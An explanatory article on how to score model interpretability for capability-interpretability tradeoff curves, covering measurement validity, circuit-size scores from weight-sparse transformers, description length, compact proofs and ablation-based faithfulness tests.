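# Scoring how interpretable a model is for capability-interpretability tradeoff curves

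## What the curve plots and what its interpretability score must do

A capability-interpretability tradeoff curve plots each AI model as a point, showing how well it performs and how well people can understand it. An ordinary neural network learns its internal methods during training, and people have to work them out afterwards. Developers can instead constrain a network so that its workings are easier to follow, but this may reduce performance. The graph is meant to help them choose by showing how much capability they would give up for a model that people can understand.

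Capability is the easier axis to score because it has accepted measures. The usual one for language models is loss, which measures the size of the model's errors when it predicts text, so lower is better. The other axis needs an interpretability score, a number meant to measure how well people can understand a model's internal workings or its behaviour, and researchers do not agree on one. DARPA, the US defence research agency, printed a smooth curve in the announcement of its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, but *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects that the curve was not based on data. Measured curves now exist. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) plotted real models, using the size of the mechanism behind each simple task as the score. It is harder to establish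 whether that score, or any of the alternatives, measures understanding.

### Reading a curve

Take four invented language models, with interpretability scores from 0 to 100 where higher means easier to understand.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Interpretability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 10 |
| B | 2.2 | 30 |
| C | 2.4 | 20 |
| D | 2.5 | 50 |

There is no reason to pick C, since B has both a lower loss and a higher score. No model beats A, B or D on both measures, so those three make up the Pareto frontier, and the tradeoff curve is the line through them. Going from A to B adds 20 points of interpretability and 0.2 of loss. Going from B to D adds another 20 points and 0.3 of loss, so on these figures, loss rises faster as interpretability increases.

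A better training method would move the frontier. For example, a model E with a loss of 2.1 and a score of 55 would beat B and D on both measures, and the new curve would run from A to E.

### The parts of a model

Most interpretability scores refer to the insides of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard description. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists are the start of the residual stream, a running record that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a block of neurons (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the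 stream, so after layer ℓ it holds

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the starting list and the other terms are what the attention heads and neurons of each layer have added. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can ask what any one part put in. A single neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back. Training sets the weights.

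The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 13.5% on the right token, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8%.

Listing what each neuron responds to often fails to explain such a network, because a single neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to unrelated things can also arise in a network that has enough neurons for all its concepts.

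A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a small second network, which researchers train after the model is finished, and it rewrites the model's activity h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ α_i φ_i

Here φ_i is a fixed direction in the space of possible activity, and α_i is its strength on the current input, which is zero for nearly every dictionary entry. Each entry is called a latent. The model's original dimensions, including its neurons, are its native coordinates. A feature is any latent or native coordinate that someone has given an explanation.

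A circuit is the subset of a model's parts, such as features or neurons, and their connections that researchers think is responsible for one task, such as comparing two numbers. The standard way to check this is ablation, which means replacing a part's activity with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. If the model can still do the task after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, that is evidence of the circuit's faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what the full model computes.

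### Several properties under one word

All of this gives us things to count, but it doesn't settle which count should be called interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the machine learning literature and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. One group concerns transparency, or how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it settles on a unique solution. The other group consists of post-hoc explanations, such as a written justification or a picture of the pixels that mattered. These can be useful without revealing how the model works, but they can also mislead.

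These properties can rank the same two models in opposite orders, which is a problem for anyone drawing a curve. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are often called more interpretable than deep networks, and they are more algorithmically transparent. But a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's performance. Its weights then apply to quantities that mean little to anyone, so the deep network may be more decomposable. No type of model is inherently simple, either. Lipton noted that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a large enough decision tree or list of rules. He advised fixing a specific definition of interpretability before making any claim about it.

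*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it in understandable terms to a human, and proposes several ways to test for it. The most direct test gives real users a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and checks whether the explanation helps. A less demanding test gives lay people a simplified task. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what change to the input would produce a different output. Later work on language models tends to use "simulatability" for forward simulation, meaning how accurately a person, or a language model standing in for one, can predict a model's outputs. This is a looser property than Lipton's,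 since someone can predict a system well without being able to step through it.

The test that takes the least effort uses a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the number of nonzero weights, instead of human subjects. Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such proxies on the condition that experiments with people had already shown that they track understanding. They also suspected that the right proxy depends on the task, because a clinician with a minute to spare at a bedside needs a different explanation from a scientist with a free afternoon.

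The choice of interpretability proxy can determine whether there is a tradeoff to plot. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in very small models, but that there is no evidence of a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability. The argument is mainly about models for practical data analysis, where people can improve a readable model by repeatedly inspecting and correcting it, so it may not carry over to large language models. Even so, a downward-sloping curve with sparsity on one axis shows only a tradeoff between capability and sparsity, and it takes a further argument to conclude that capability trades off against interpretability.

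### The model, the tool and the explanation

Each point on the curve represents a model, so its score has to describe the model. Most scores describe something else, such as the quality of an SAE or of neuron explanations. If two researchers each train an SAE on model B and one does it better, a score for SAE quality will put B at two different positions on the graph, although B has not changed. Similarly, if a better writer, human or machine, describes B's neurons more accurately, the score for those descriptions goes up even though the neurons are the same.

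Much of the literature on standards concerns tools and explanations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of method on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three standards, and SAEs fail on reproducibility. Under the definition used in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid mechanistic explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make testable predictions. The same model can have both valid and invalid explanations.

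Four families of score are candidates for the vertical axis:

- Circuit scores count the parts or connections in the smallest circuit that still performs a task, usually with some check on faithfulness.
- Explanation scores measure how well a written description of a feature predicts where that feature is active.
- SAE benchmark suites run a battery of tests on the sparse autoencoders that researchers have trained on a model.
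- Simulatability studies measure how accurately people, or language models in their place, predict what a model will do.

The SAE suites measure the quality of a tool, and explanation scores measure the quality of explanations. Circuit scores and simulatability come closer to describing the model, but circuit scores depend on the procedure used to search for the circuit, and simulatability depends on who is predicting the model's behavior and what help they get. A researcher can try to turn any of these measures into a score for models by applying one fixed procedure to every model and attributing the remaining differences to the models. That works only if the procedure suits all the models equally well.

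### Four tests for a score

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, and they have worked out how such measurements can go wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods into computer science.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it claims to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe American healthcare software that was meant to find the patients with the greatest need for care but used the cost of their past care to estimate that need. Patients with poor access to care had lower costs for the same needs, so the software missed many of the people it was meant to find. An interpretability score can go wrong in the same way, for example by tracking a model's size. A valid score should agree with other sound measures of understanding, should not follow unrelated properties, and should predict something useful,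 such as whether people can find a model's faults. It should also be low where there is nothing to understand, which researchers can check with a null model, a comparison system such as a network with random weights.

Reliability means that repeating the measurement gives about the same answer. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness, and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the jump more likely came from a flaw in the measure. For an interpretability score, repeating the measurement might involve a new random seed, another sample of text or a different set of tasks. If model B scores 30 on one run and 45 on the next, its 10-point lead over C is weak evidence that B is more interpretable.

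An interpretability score is comparable across architectures if the same number stands for the same amount of understanding in models of different designs. Psychologists' term for the general property is measurement invariance, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls for across models, languages and settings. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, the stored examples to which some models match new cases. Ten features and ten prototypes may take very different amounts of effort to understand. Tradeoff curves can hardly avoid this problem, because the interpretable models on them often have a different design from the ordinary ones.

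The last test is whether the score resists gaming, since a score can work well until people start to aim for it. Lipton gave the example of credit ratings, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming any more able to repay. Teachers whose jobs depended on the effectiveness scores had reason to teach to the test. Model training is an extreme case of aiming at a number, because an optimizer will make any change that lowers its objective, including changes that leave the model as hard to understand as before.

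### Ranking models and measuring a slope

What a score must do also depends on what people want to learn from the curve. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by what can be inferred from their numbers. On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, the numbers give the order of the minerals but not how much harder one is than the next. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences between values also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Stevens notes that if a scale still serves its purpose after all its values are squared, it is not an interval scale.

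If the four invented models' interpretability scores are squared and divided by 100, A, B, C and D get 1, 9, 4 and 25. The order is the same, B still beats C on both interpretability and loss, and the frontier still consists of A, B and D. An ordinal score is therefore enough to rank the models and find the frontier, but not to interpret the slope. With the original scores, loss rises by 0.010 per point from A to B and by 0.015 per point from B to D, so the increase in loss per point grows along the frontier. With the squared scores, the same steps add 0.025 and about 0.019 per point, so the increase shrinks. The models are the same in both cases, so the curve can't settle which description is right unless there is a reason to prefer one set of scores.

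Averages have the same problem, because a mean over several tasks assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Stevens thought that averaging ordinal data often led to fruitful results and that banning it would do little good, but he urged caution about the conclusions.

The capability loss can be expressed as an effective-compute penalty, the factor of extra training compute that an interpretable model needs to match an ordinary one. This gives the capability side a more natural unit but doesn't change the interpretability side. Some interpretability scores are plain counts, such as the number of connections in a circuit. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) lists a similar count, the number of parameters, among the quantities with a true zero, for which even ratios make sense. But as a measure of understanding, the number of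 connections may still be only ordinal. Cutting a circuit from 1,000 connections to 900 removes as many as cutting another from 110 to 10, but only the second cut leaves a circuit that a person could take in at a glance.

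## Scoring a model by the size of its circuits

Gao and colleagues plotted a model's pretraining loss against the number of connections in its circuits. They reasoned that if a model is easy to untangle, each simple behaviour should come from a small group of parts that works on its own. Counting the connections in those groups scores the model directly from its weights, without relying on written descriptions.

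### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every number, or channel, in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Their models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and most have 8 layers and 2,048 residual stream channels. They trained the models on Python code that larger OpenAI models had generated.

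Training begins with a dense network. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It usually reduces the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also limits activations, leaving about a quarter of them nonzero wherever it applies this limit.

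One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, stays dense. It adjusts the output based only on the most recent token, so the sparse weights don't have to memorize which token tends to follow which. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, none of which count towards a circuit's size under the definitions below. Leaving them out is defensible, since the table's job is easy to state, but it means the score excludes part of the model because someone has already judged it to be simple.

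### From a task to a number

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in a piece of Python. One task is to choose a single or double quote to close a string. Another is to choose `.add` or `+=` to follow a variable's name. The correct choice depends on whether the code defined the variable as a set or a string.

A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel (one number in a head's query, key or value), or a single residual channel at a point where a layer reads from or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest neuron circuit, in which one neuron reads one channel and writes to one channel, therefore has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

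For each task, the pruning program looks for a small circuit as follows:

1. It gives every node an on/off switch, called a mask, that applies to all prompts and all token positions. Switching a node off freezes its activity at its average over the pretraining text, which is known as mean ablation.
2. An optimizer learns which switches to turn off. It minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for each node still on. An on/off switch has no slope for the optimizer to follow, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
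3. The program then searches for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15, after rescaling the pruned model's outputs, which are often badly calibrated.
4. It counts the edges that remain.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% on the right token, while an even guess between the two options gives a loss of 0.69. The model's score is the geometric mean of its 20 edge counts, and lower is better.

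The search is fairly compute-intensive. Its settings matter so much that the researchers retuned them for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. Scoring one model on all 20 tasks therefore takes 5,120 runs. The result is only the smallest circuit that the search found. The optimizer's penalty counts nodes, although the score counts edges, and Gao and colleagues wrote that it would be ideal to prune edges directly. They also found that the search often left in nodes with almost no effect. A better search could therefore improve a model's score without any change to the model.

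### Closing a string with nine edges

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists its parts as five residual channels, two neurons, and one attention head's query-key channel and value channel. Two of the residual channels count twice because one layer writes to them and a later one reads from them, which makes seven residual nodes. The two neurons, plus the query, key and value counted as separate nodes, bring the total to 12.

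The circuit works in two steps. When the model reads an opening quote, the two neurons in the first layer use the token's representation to compute a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote, and a quote classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. This takes six edges. Then, at the end of the string, an attention head copies information from the opening quote. The detector supplies the head's key, so the head attends to the opening quote and skips the text in between. The classifier supplies the value that the head copies forward, which the model uses to choose which quote to print. The remaining three edges link the detector to the key, the classifier to the value, and the value to the output channel. The query needs no edge because it is effectively constant.

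The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the network as a whole, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few other edges, Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could work out the circuit by following its connections, without knowing the task in advance.

Their bracket-counting circuit closes a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is inside another list. Each opening bracket puts a signal into three residual channels, and an attention head averages that signal over all the preceding text. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold, so the model outputs `]]` only when the depth signal is strong enough.

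This explanation led to correct predictions, which are better evidence of understanding than a small diagram would be. If it is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average, and adding one made the model close a flat list with `]]`. A very long list should dilute the average, and the full model started to fail on long nested lists.

In simplified form, the bracket circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the string circuit. But its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with a further 1,217 edges, after removing some redundant parts by hand and rescaling others to compensate. They thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without task-specific data. The published score counts only the edges inside the two hand-trimmed circuits, which makes the bracket circuit the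 smaller one (4 edges against 9), but it is the larger one if all the edges attached to their main parts are counted (283 against 41).

### How sparsity and size move a model

Gao and colleagues compared sparse with dense training by pruning one model of each kind, with about the same pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, and the gap was about the same whichever target loss they used. When they instead ablated the circuit and left everything else in place, performance on the tasks collapsed. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) argues that a pruned circuit can still mislead people about how the full model works.

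The researchers then varied sparsity and size separately. Making more of the weights zero while keeping the total number fixed shrinks the circuits but raises the loss, so the model moves along the frontier. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both measures, which moves the frontier itself. A wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible places to put them. Longer training was less helpful because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

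The models on this curve have between about 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in their November 2026 survey Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary training to reach the same capability. The exact positions of the points deserve some caution because the experiments used slightly different settings at different times, which makes numbers hard to compare across graphs.

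### What the edge count leaves out

Gao and colleagues wrote that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability." To find out whether people could understand the circuits, they picked three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of a researcher's time for each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks a variable's type. Many nodes in the more complex circuits also do other jobs, and some carry information in how strongly they activate, so explaining when they activate isn't enough.

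Sparser models, meaning those with fewer nonzero weights, did better on the first measurement but generally worse on a second one in the same paper. For the second, the researchers replaced the activity of each node in a circuit with one of two values and checked how well the circuit still performed. If it still performs well, its nodes are easier to explain, because their exact strength doesn't matter. The comparison held total model size constant, and the results were noisy.

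Other evidence in favour of sparse models doesn't depend on circuit size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in dense models. This makes it more likely that the 16-fold gap reflects a real difference in how easy the models are to understand, though it doesn't show that the difference is 16-fold.

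### The evaluator's choices

Researchers have to choose the tasks, the target loss, the unit of counting and the averaging rule before they can report an edge count.

The tasks here are short, unambiguous and all in Python. A model may have tiny circuits for closing quotes but large, tangled ones for everything else it does, and the score would not reflect this. The target loss made little difference to the comparison between the sparse and dense models. It could easily change the ranking of two other models, though, if one gets a task roughly right with a small circuit but needs many more parts to get it exactly right.

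Which of two models scores as more interpretable can depend on whether we count edges or nodes in their circuits. Suppose a circuit links 50 nodes in one layer to 50 in the next. In a dense model, it has 2,500 edges. If only 1 weight in 100 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are spread evenly, it has about 25. The edge count falls 100-fold, but a reader still has to understand 100 nodes.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained models, retrained them to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. These circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, than the original model's circuits, but slightly more nodes (15.6% to 15.9% of all nodes, compared with 15.0%). They had fewer weights only because the whole model did. The results also depended on details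 of the circuit search. For one pruned model, showing the images sorted by class instead of shuffled changed the gap in circuit size from about 1.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

Zhang's result means that a lower edge count is weak evidence of simplicity unless the node count falls too. It doesn't overturn the 16-fold figure, because Zhang's models became sparse after training, and Zhang suggests that a network that is sparse during training can organize its computation around the constraint.

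Researchers can also divide the same model into different units. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites each weight matrix of an ordinary model as the product of two sparse matrices and uses the coordinates between them as nodes. On models up to Qwen3.5-27B, this gave smaller circuits than other methods at the same fidelity to the original model. Some of the dense model's 16-fold disadvantage may therefore come from counting nodes in its native coordinates, where superposition would spread each concept over many nodes.

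The averaging rule matters when a model's circuits vary a lot in size. Take two invented models and two tasks:

| Model | Edges, task 1 | Edges, task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1,000 | 505 | 100 |
| G | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

G looks simpler under the arithmetic mean, which adds the two counts and divides by two, but F looks simpler under the geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root. Halving any circuit improves the geometric mean by the same proportion, so cutting F's first circuit from 10 edges to 5 improves the score as much as cutting its second from 1,000 to 500. This suits claims about ratios, such as "16 times smaller", and keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score. But someone who needs to understand every behaviour would probably prefer G, since F's 1,000-edge circuit may be too complex for anyone to understand.

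### Description length

Another way to measure size is to count bits. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to send it to someone who knows the code. The minimum description length principle favours the model that minimizes

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the model and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the second term is equivalent to the model's loss on the data. The formula therefore adds together a capability term and a size term, which a tradeoff curve would plot on separate axes.

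A bit count captures information that a count of weights misses. In principle, as the same paper notes, a network could store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight, which would count as one edge but take a great many bits. A bit count also includes the information needed to locate each edge. Pointing to one weight among 2^24 (about 17 million) takes 24 bits, and pointing to one among 2^30 (about a billion) takes 30. With 8 bits for each weight's value, a nine-edge circuit takes 9 × 32 = 288 bits in the smaller model and 9 × 38 = 342 in the larger one. The edge count is nine in both, so the gain from making models wider would look a little smaller in bits than in edges.

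Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. If L0 latents out of a dictionary of D are active, and each strength takes B bits, the description of one token's activity takes at most about

L0 × (B + log2 D) bits.

For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active latents, 25,000 dictionary entries and 7-bit strengths, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one latent is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but it multiplies the two terms in the brackets, where the formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The autoencoder still has the shortest description, although it reproduces the activity only approximately. A score that counted only active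 latents would rank the one-entry-per-text dictionary above the autoencoder.

These sums are quick once someone has chosen a code and found the parts to describe. The slow step is finding parts with a short description. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for a model's weights by splitting them into simple components that add up to the original, most of which are unnecessary on any one input. Measuring exactly how much each component matters would mean running the model once for every combination of ablated components, which is 2^100 runs for 100 components. They used an approximation instead and tested it on toy models.

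In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They searched for the combinations of partial ablations that do the most damage, which is a harder test than trying random ones. To predict which components matter on each input, they trained a helper network whose main layers have about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the language model. They also raise the open question of which kind of description should be short.

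*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures the explanation instead of the weights. It looks for the least complex explanation that stays within a chosen limit on error, where error is the amount of information needed to correct the explanation. This resembles finding the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss.

The number of bits in a description can't show whether people can understand it, because a short description can be as unreadable as a compressed file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add the condition that people must be able to understand each feature separately, so that explaining several together requires no more than explaining each one.

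### The length of a proof

Understanding how a model works should make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to measure understanding. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no neurons, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a given value. Each proof is mostly a calculation on the model's weights, so they measured its length by counting arithmetic operations.

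| Proof method | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its three paths | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The first method requires no understanding of the model. The second uses the model's division into three paths: one that determines which numbers to attend to, one that copies them, and one that bypasses attention. Gross and colleagues proved that, for this design, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The third method also uses their finding that the trained models attend much more strongly to larger numbers and copy what they attend to, so the proof can treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group.

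The guarantee weakens because the proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, whereas mean ablation sets those parts to their average. The tightness of the guarantee is therefore a check on faithfulness. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were generally tighter for models that matched the simplified explanation more closely, so *Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs as a way to grade a mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

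Running a short proof takes little compute. With 20 numbers instead of four, trying every input would take about 2^148 operations, but the three-path proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes. Creating the proof takes a lot of human work, because someone has to reverse-engineer the model and then design a proof around the result. Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies for this task.

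Larger models also pose a problem because an explanation can leave small errors in several parts of the network. The proof must allow for the worst possible combination of these errors, so the guarantee can become worthless even if the real errors are tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, proofs about a deep network might be long even when people understand its main mechanism well.

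To put proof length on a tradeoff curve, an evaluator would have to fix the level of accuracy the proof must guarantee. For example, the score could be the length of the shortest known proof that the model achieves at least 90% of its true accuracy. As with pruning, a better search for proofs could then improve the score of an unchanged model. The proof strategies carried over from one trained model to another because all the models had the same simple design, and a model with neurons would need new strategies.

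## Checking that a small circuit is faithful to the model

Unlike a proof, an edge count doesn't test whether a circuit is faithful to the model. Gao and colleagues' pruning program searches for a small set of nodes that performs a task correctly, but those nodes may do so differently from the full model.

Suppose a model uses 400 edges to close quoted strings, but the pruning program finds 9 edges that also produce the right quotes when everything else is frozen at its average. A score of 9 would describe a method the model doesn't use. Researchers have found subnetworks that do well on vision tasks inside networks with random weights, so a successful search doesn't show that the model had the circuit before the search.

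### Sufficiency and necessity

The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the result with the full model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined this test on a widely studied circuit in GPT-2, which Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. The circuit performs indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

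A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two names' logits survives the ablation:

logit difference recovered = 100% × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

The circuit is run with everything else in the model ablated. If the full model scores the correct name, "Mary", 4 higher than the wrong one and the circuit scores it 3 higher, the circuit recovers 75% of the full model's margin. A result above 100% means the circuit's margin is larger than the full model's, and a result below zero means the circuit scores the wrong name higher.

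A result near 100% is evidence that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. A circuit is necessary if the model can't do the task without it, which researchers test by ablating the circuit and leaving everything else alone. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so this test needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also ablate a random set with the same number and types of parts, and calculate

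necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

If a model normally scores 90%, falls to 81% without the random parts and falls to 18% without the circuit, necessity is 0.7.

A circuit can pass both tests and still mislead people. Its parts may be necessary because every task needs them, and they may be sufficient only in the ablated network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduces statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. It applies these tests to six published circuits.

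### Six choices in an ablation test

Before running an ablation test, researchers have to settle six things, which Miller and colleagues set out as follows:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, or SAE latents |
| Component | A node, an edge between two nodes, or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, the average, the value on another input (resampling), or random noise |
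| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a run on an altered prompt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same combination of ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes, used averages and distinguished between token positions, and their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the figure rose substantially. Ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives from a node, rather than what all of them receive. The score fell when they ablated at every token position and when they resampled activations instead of averaging them, although the effect of resampling was not statistically significant for edges. Across the combinations,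 scores ranged from below zero to above 100%.

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis was about edges at particular positions, so the most appropriate test ablates edges at those positions. The circuit's median score on this test was well over 100%, which means the circuit is missing something that normally suppresses the answer.

The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or about 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores on their circuit, including tens of thousands of percent on a few prompts. A circuit can therefore have a good average score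 even if its logit difference is far too large on some prompts and too small on others, so Miller and colleagues advise looking at the worst cases as well.

These choices also affect the size of the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a model's weights, so researchers know in advance how the model works. One of the models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x's. An edge in this model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave out the edge, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include it.

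Neither answer is wrong. Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task, and that someone has to decide whether working out the positions is part of it. A circuit size on a tradeoff curve is therefore incomplete without its ablation method, like a temperature without a unit.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments on English instead of Python, using models trained on simple stories. The three tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

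The main result mostly held. At the same task loss, the sparse models needed fewer nodes than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models needed fewer, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable. For instance, one node was positive when the first name was female and negative when it was male, and it suppressed "him".

The researcher then tried a nonsense version of the "he" or "she" task, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, meaning a typical probability of over 95% on the nonsense answer. The real task took about 10 nodes at a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed fewer nodes. But since pruning can find a 30-node circuit for a task the model doesn't perform, a circuit of that size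 is poor evidence of how the model performs a real task.

Comparing activity before and after pruning showed that some circuits worked differently from the full model:

- In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned model it attends equally to every token, and gets the right answer only because the remaining value nodes hardly respond to anything except names.
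- One node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.
- The node that seemed to track the first name's gender doesn't do so in the full model, where its activity on the last token is unrelated to that name.
- A node that detects questions in the pruned model doesn't detect them in the full model.

Pruning also produced different circuits on different runs. For the task with two names, the training prompts always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by the shortcut of choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. These methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different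 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

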